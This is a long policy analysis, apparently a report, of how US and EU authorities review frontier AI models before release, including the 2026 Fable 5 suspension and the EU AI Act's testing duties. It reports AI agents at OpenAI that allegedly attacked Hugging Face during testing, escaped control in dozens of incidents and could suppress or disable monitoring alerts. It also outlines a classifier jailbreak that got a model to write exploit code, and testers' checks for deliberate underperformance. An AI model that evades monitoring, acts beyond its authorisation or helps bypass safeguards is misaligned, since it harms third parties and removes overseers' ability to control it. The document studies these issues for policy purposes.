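There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, as AISI and Irregular do with many of theirs. A developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and a hostile government could learn from published tests which attacks American agencies consider most dangerous. The lists of trusted partners also need some protection, because thieves could use them to find a powerful model with fewer safeguards.

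None of this justifies hiding the procedure. Without revealing any tests, officials could publish who conducts a review, how long it lasts, what protections a developer gets and how the developer can contest a finding. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the process with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can examine. Drug makers know what evidence they must supply even though much of their data stays confidential.

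Secrecy also favours the companies that were included in the framework's preview. Stan notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. They cannot prepare for rules they have not seen, and some worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

The arguments for keeping the scheme voluntary are stronger. A voluntary scheme could start within two months, whereas a law might have taken years. The White House said that reviewing every new model would chill free speech and innovation, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The same article quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who called the order "a step in the right direction" but was concerned that it is vague about how models are chosen. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think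 tank, had supported voluntary testing through CAISI and warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations.

Critics from left and right reply that the choke point already exists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer. It adds that an administration could secretly make one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

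The critics are right that developers now have strong reasons to cooperate, but calling the order itself "licensing" overstates it. A licensing law would have criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, and developers have none of these. They face less formal control than drug companies, but also have less protection from arbitrary decisions.

### Coverage and the NSA's double role

The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

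The first has not been a serious problem so far, judging by who came to the White House in August. Google also said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The second is the main weakness, since the scheme reportedly leaves out open models and the order covers only hacking. On the third, thirty days should be enough to run existing tests, as SecureBio's shorter review suggests, but not to build a new one when a model does something unexpected.

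The service also pointed out that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It warned that gathering details of powerful models and unpatched flaws in federal systems gives hackers an attractive target.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises concerns that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. A badly designed benchmark could miss a dangerous model for months, and the people best placed to notice would be those who designed it. The federation also objects that there are no published criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a company deserves that status.

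The federation proposes two changes that would leave the benchmark classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would then consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

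This fix is sensible and fairly cheap. But the assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work, so an assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is poor. Publishing the partner criteria would be the more valuable of the two changes, because companies and journalists could then check the government's choices against them. Neither change would extend the scheme to other hazards or settle what happens after a bad result.

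### September to November 2026

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. As the title suggests, the government cannot enforce the agreement in court.

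On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to an October report in the Washington Examiner. His appointment put a second intelligence official in a leading role on AI. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered questions, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

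CAISI is now called CAISSI, and its guidance refers to "super intelligence", or SI. The civilian body is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much such systems help people with a task, while the NSA's benchmark remains classified.

President Trump has made statements both for and against restrictions on AI. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". All of these remarks are consistent with a voluntary scheme backed by occasional pressure, so they give developers little idea of what to expect from the next review.

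Congress may force more disclosure. After large Democratic gains in the midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised the law firm's clients to expect more congressional oversight and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Because the exemptions in the freedom-of-information law do not apply to Congress, a committee could demand the seven-page framework in January without waiting for the courts to decide Protect Democracy's case. The White House could still resist by claiming executive privilege.

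## The Fable 5 suspension and other case-by-case interventions

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, and an informal request to persuade OpenAI to delay the general release of another model. It used these methods because officials were still writing the voluntary testing framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. In November California sued OpenAI over an attack by models the company was testing.

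### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

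Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

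Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The department barred all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

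### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Commerce gave no details of its security concern in the letter, so the public learned the government's reasons mostly from statements to the press and online posts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort".

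Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which another official gave a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but no fix would help if officials objected to what the model could do.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. The company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, and sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It had made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user can therefore bypass the classifiers without obtaining anything harmful, and Anthropic says the Amazon researchers did this.

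Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

Anthropic was defending its own product, but other researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat these tests fairly easily. The company also says that CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has the better argument about the jailbreak itself. Officials still had some reason to worry, because the bypass became known within three days of the launch and nobody could know that Friday whether a broader one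 would follow.

### Export controls and a hosted model

The Export Administration Regulations govern what US companies may send abroad. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security usually adds controls through public rule-making, but it can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says the Anthropic order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

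The regulations cover sending a controlled item out of the country and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Neither fits a hosted model well, because a user in Paris who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets text back while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not a "release" of technology. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The House also seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely.

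The government could make two arguments in response. The first concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on its answers. If foreigners can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access resembles a transfer of technology. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The second argument is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That might justify controlling those answers, but Commerce's letter covered the models as a whole.

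Commerce also relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the ban also covered Canadians and Britons, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would support. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, but he wrote a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain, which is probably the better assessment.

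The legal case for the control was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but keeping them away from the models could have removed some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak. The control was also badly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital's security team lost access.

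### How Commerce lifted the order

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that major US firms and government agencies gained access. Fable 5, the public version with much stronger safeguards, stayed offline. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after shutting it down.

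Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime. It blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often.

Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It had to restrict Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. The company also promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing. A dispute over one jailbreak thus led to a private arrangement for reviewing Anthropic's later models. The Atlantic Council notes that the bureau often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, whereas this agreement gives the next company no clear guidance.

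Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily other people could find the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. But it might score high on the last two, because the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Officials would need a rule for weighing one score against another to decide when to act, and Anthropic's outline did not include one.

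### OpenAI's delayed launch

Meanwhile, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

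OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. About 20 partners got access, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Stack. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI had judged the flagship version, Sol, to be below its Critical threshold for hacking, so its safety framework would have allowed an ordinary launch with suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and everyone else.

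CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

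A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. That was not a usable threshold, because GPT-5.5 had matched the original Mythos Preview by early May and remained on general sale throughout.

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two models, named in the order | One series, named in the request |
| Hazards | Hacking, through a reported jailbreak | Hacking |
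| Stage | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Tester | Amazon found the jailbreak, and CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards | CAISI, with help from OpenAI |
| Result | A ban on foreign access, which shut the models down for everyone | A 13-day limited preview and unspecified changes |

### Was this licensing?

When Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. OpenAI had said it had received a green light from government leaders.

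The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps have together created a de facto licensing system, in which officials now decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center concludes that a programme is not voluntary if the government punishes companies for declining its requests.

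"Licensing" was an accurate description of Anthropic's situation for 18 days, because an "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement. The White House's July statement was legally correct about OpenAI, since no rule required the company to wait. But OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could safely refuse, and it could hardly appeal, because officially nobody had made a decision.

### Costs to users, allies and developers

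The shutdown affected a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Legion LegalTech, a US start-up, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company claimed that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, so the case may never settle whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

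The order deprived allies of a defensive tool. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Cyber defenders in other partner countries also lost access. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China.

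Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as an example of what can happen when countries rely too heavily on certain models. European demands for home-grown AI predated the Commerce order, though it may well have strengthened them. The EU had launched its "tech sovereignty" initiative earlier in June.

The interventions hurt developers mainly by creating uncertainty. The research firm Gartner told clients that this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model customers were already using, and that it probably would not be the last (reported in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, called the interventions "hugely bearish" for investors. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the OpenAI request that restricting access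 to the best American models could undercut the president's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

Most of this evidence is predictions from the first few weeks rather than measured losses. Use of Chinese open models did surge around that time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but Axios linked the rise to customers trying to cut costs.

### Did a missing process cause the interventions?

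Many critics blame the events of June on the lack of an agreed review process. Their argument has four steps:

1. A hazard comes to light when a model is already on sale or about to be.
2. Government and industry have no agreed test of how serious it is, and no threshold for acting.
3. Officials want to act anyway, so they reach for powers that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.
4. Those powers have the wrong triggers and the wrong scope, so officials act late and affect far more people than the hazard requires.

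The Fable 5 order fits all four steps. Anthropic later acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, which left governments without a standard for when to act. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites a source who said that a way of rating jailbreaks might have made the export controls unnecessary. The article also reports that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, and that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI action plan.

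The GPT-5.6 case supports only part of the argument. Officials intervened before general release, and they made a request rather than using a legal power created for another purpose. The lack of an established process therefore does not always delay intervention, but officials acted without a published threshold both here and in the Fable 5 suspension.

The government also had more of a process than the argument suggests. It had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so it had access to the model. Biden's reporting rule, which some critics wish Trump had kept, would therefore probably have added little. Officials most needed a rule for deciding what to do when somebody found a jailbreak that the testers had missed.

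#### The quarrel with Anthropic

Another explanation is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled it a supply-chain risk. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

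The ruling dealt with the Pentagon dispute, not the export order, but it makes a hostile motive behind the order easier to believe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

Other evidence points to a real security concern. The warning came from Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic's success. The White House also restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although it had no comparable feud with OpenAI. Commerce lifted the order once Anthropic had blocked the technique and accepted conditions, which would have been unlikely if the goal were to ruin the company.

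The quarrel may explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, but the cases also differed in other ways. Fable 5 was already public, and by the government's account Anthropic had refused to cooperate, whereas OpenAI agreed to wait. The quarrel probably made the intervention harsher, but it does not explain why officials intervened at all.

#### Emergency powers

Even a good review system needs emergency powers. Drug regulators approve medicines in advance and still sometimes have to pull one from the market, so an emergency order does not by itself show that a review process is missing. The Center for American Progress, a sharp critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

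This is a good reason not to treat every intervention as a failure of process, but it does less to justify how officials handled this one. They published no criteria for suspending a model and provided no clear way to contest the decision. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require such safeguards. The request to OpenAI is also hard to explain as a response to an emergency, because officials made it before general release and did not point to a particular flaw in GPT-5.6.

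### After the August framework

Federal interventions seem to have become rarer since the White House finished its framework on 3 August, as one would expect if the lack of a process caused the June interventions. There is no publicly known federal order against GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, even though OpenAI had rated both Astra models Critical for hacking.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Developers may have learned to settle objections privately before announcing a launch. OpenAI also chose to restrict GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous functions, which left officials less to demand. Relations with Anthropic had improved too. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Trump said around the time of the G7 summit in June that the company was no longer a national-security threat. Because the framework is still secret, outsiders cannot separate its effect from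 the effects of these other factors.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The next major intervention came from California. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which the company's models had carried out during testing. One of those models was Sol, which CAISI had tested shortly before its public release on 9 July. The federal framework addresses what users might do with a model after release, and appears to give little protection against what the model might do inside the company.

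According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

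SB 53, California's frontier AI law, does not apply well to the attack, and Bonta relied on two general laws instead. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Here too, an official has used laws written for other purposes to address an AI hazard, four months after the event.

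The suit has advantages over the federal interventions because the allegations are public, OpenAI can answer them, and a judge will decide. OpenAI says Bonta appears to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly fair, since Anthropic's models have also taken unauthorised actions on real websites, but the known incidents at Anthropic were much less serious. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. To prove that, the state will have to show what the company knew before July.

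The possible fines depend on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each person OpenAI misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

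A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models could matter more than any money it has to pay, but litigation is slower than model development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after Bonta filed the suit.

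## What the EU AI Act requires before release

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to test their most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. But the developer runs the tests, judges the results and decides whether the model is safe enough to release, without needing anyone's approval.

The Act states these duties in a few lines. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. Together they give fairly clear answers to the first four of the five questions:

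| Question | Answer | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those that match the most advanced ones, presumed above 10^25 training operations, and any that the Commission designates | Act |
| Hazards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; large-scale manipulation; and any other systemic risk the developer identifies | Code |
| Stage | Lighter tests during development, a full assessment before release, and another before major changes | Code |
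| Tester | The developer, plus independent outsiders unless one of two exceptions applies | Code |

The consequences of a bad result depend largely on how the European Commission uses its power to investigate and fine developers, which it has had since 2 August 2026.

### Which models are covered

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

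Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

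Developers can estimate the training computation of a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust its weights. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models and to an example from the Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*:

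| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large imaginary model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Smaller imaginary model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| The Commission's example | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |

The smaller imaginary model would cross the line if its developer used about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Developers can also calculate the computing used by multiplying the time the chips ran by their speed. Another of the Commission's examples has 1 billion parameters but took 370,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is almost nine times as many operations as the 3.8-billion-parameter model took, so the size of a model alone is a poor guide to whether the law covers it.

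The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, so the large imaginary model would have to meet the EU's testing duties but would fall outside SB 53. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter think the EU threshold will soon be too low. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, whereas estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but the July 2026 text of the Act still had the original figure.

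Designation is meant to cover small but capable models that fall below the computing threshold. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, which makes sense because hacking ability depends heavily on both. But officials have to know about a model before they can designate it. The developer of a model below the threshold must still notify them if the model has high-impact capabilities, but has to recognise those capabilities without a computing figure to go by.

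### Notification and release

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the computing threshold or otherwise reach high-impact capabilities. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they will often know this before training starts. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before release, whereas the US government depends on developers to volunteer the information. The notification must include an estimate of the computation and the method used to calculate it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

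The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A developer that stops testing while it waits for an answer therefore takes a legal risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider, and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

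"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the Union for the first time, whether through a download, a cloud service or an app. A limited release to a few European customers can therefore count, wherever the developer is based. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties as developers of closed ones, whereas the US voluntary programme reportedly excludes open models.

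Anyone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the large imaginary model, that would be more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does this would not normally have any of these duties. The original developer has to consider the danger of safeguards being removed before publishing the weights.

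The law is less clear about models that a company keeps for itself. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that used such a model inside a European business could therefore be subject to the full duties. It is much harder to argue that the Act covers an American company that uses an unreleased model only in its California offices.

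### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay
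- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify a particular test, pass mark or minimum testing period, and it does not require an outside tester. A developer could read all four duties and still not know whether two days of testing by its own staff would be enough. The Code answers some of these questions.

### From a training plan to a framework

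The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the whole life of a model. Suppose that a company that has signed the Code plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model, which it calls Heron, and to release it on 1 June 2027. Its main deadlines would be:

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The company settles the training plan and knows that Heron will exceed 10^25 operations |
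| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 15 March | Last day to approve its safety framework, if it notified on 15 February |
| 22 March | Last day to give the AI Office the framework, if it approved it on 15 March |
| April | Training ends and the full risk assessment begins |
| 1 June | Release, with the model report due by the same day |
| 22 June | Last day for the full report if the AI Office accepts a delay |
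| 1 December | Updated report due if Heron is still one of the company's most capable models |

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework that explains how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will add as the model becomes more dangerous. The company must also estimate when one of its models will reach the next level of risk. The large American developers already had their own frameworks, but the Code adds a deadline and outside scrutiny by the AI Office, which receives the framework without redactions.

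The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release, even if it notified the Commission late. The Code applies this deadline only to the framework, although CMS describes it as applying to the full risk assessment. Under the Code, the company could finish assessing Heron the day before release.

During training, the company runs lighter tests, often automated, at points that it chooses and justifies in the framework. It might run them each time the training computation doubles, or before employees get access. These tests don't have to meet the Code's full standards. The company needs to complete the full assessment only before it places the model on the market, unless a lighter test or an incident gives it reason to do more. Staff could therefore use Heron for weeks after only the lighter tests.

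### Finding and testing the risks

The company must assess Heron for four named risks:

- **Weapons:** making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.
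- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or threats to privacy. This is much broader than the US order, which covers only hacking. The Code also treats loss of control as a separate risk, so testers have to examine how a model tends to behave as well as what it could help a criminal do.

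For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how its abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. For hacking, one scenario might be a criminal gang using Heron to shut down a hospital. The estimate can be a probability, or just a word such as "moderate", which would be hard for an outsider to challenge.

The testing standards are more demanding. Testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in each scenario and should get, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. A company that capped Heron at 10 million tokens per hacking test would have trouble showing compliance if the gang in its scenario could afford 50 million. But the Code does not set a token limit or a number of runs, so two companies could both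 claim to follow it and get very different results for the same model.

The Code recommends at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 business days. This doesn't necessarily fall short of the Code, because the figure is only guidance and SecureBio already had suitable tests.

### Independent testers and the exceptions

Besides running its own tests, the company must have qualified outsiders evaluate Heron. They need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and good information security, and they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company chooses the evaluators, explains its choice to the AI Office and must give them adequate access, time and computing power. Signatories therefore have to use outside testers before release by default, which none of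 the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind requires.

One exception applies if the company looks early for qualified testers, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exception is reasonable for a rare specialism, but testers are scarce, and a company reluctant to accept outside review could write a call that few organisations could answer.

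The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company has to show that the new model raises no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor differences, and has no known changes that would materially increase the risk. The earlier model must have been through the full process or have been on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, and the company must have no other reasonable grounds to consider that model unsafe.

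The developer applies this test to each risk separately. A new frontier model will rarely qualify for the exception on hacking, where scores have risen fast, but it could come close on biology, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. The weakened refusals in that model's first version would probably rule out the exception if the developer knew about them. But SecureBio, an outside tester, reported the problem, and a developer that relied on benchmark scores to skip outside testing might never have learned of it. The exception would be safer if developers had to rerun their safeguard tests before claiming it.

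### The developer decides

The company judges Heron against risk tiers it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company's top hacking tier might be the ability to take over a hardened corporate network. If Heron failed all ten attempts, the company could not conclude from this alone that the model was below that tier, because ten failures are still consistent with a true success rate of about 26%. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail, but the company decides how wide that margin should be.

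If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. It has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the chapter has no clause letting a developer lower its safeguards because a competitor has released something equally dangerous. But companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they could try to include the same reasoning there.

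No EU official has to agree with the result before release. A careless company could set a lenient threshold, find that its model passes and put it on sale the same day. The company would have to defend that decision to the AI Office afterwards, which gives it some reason to be careful.

### The model report

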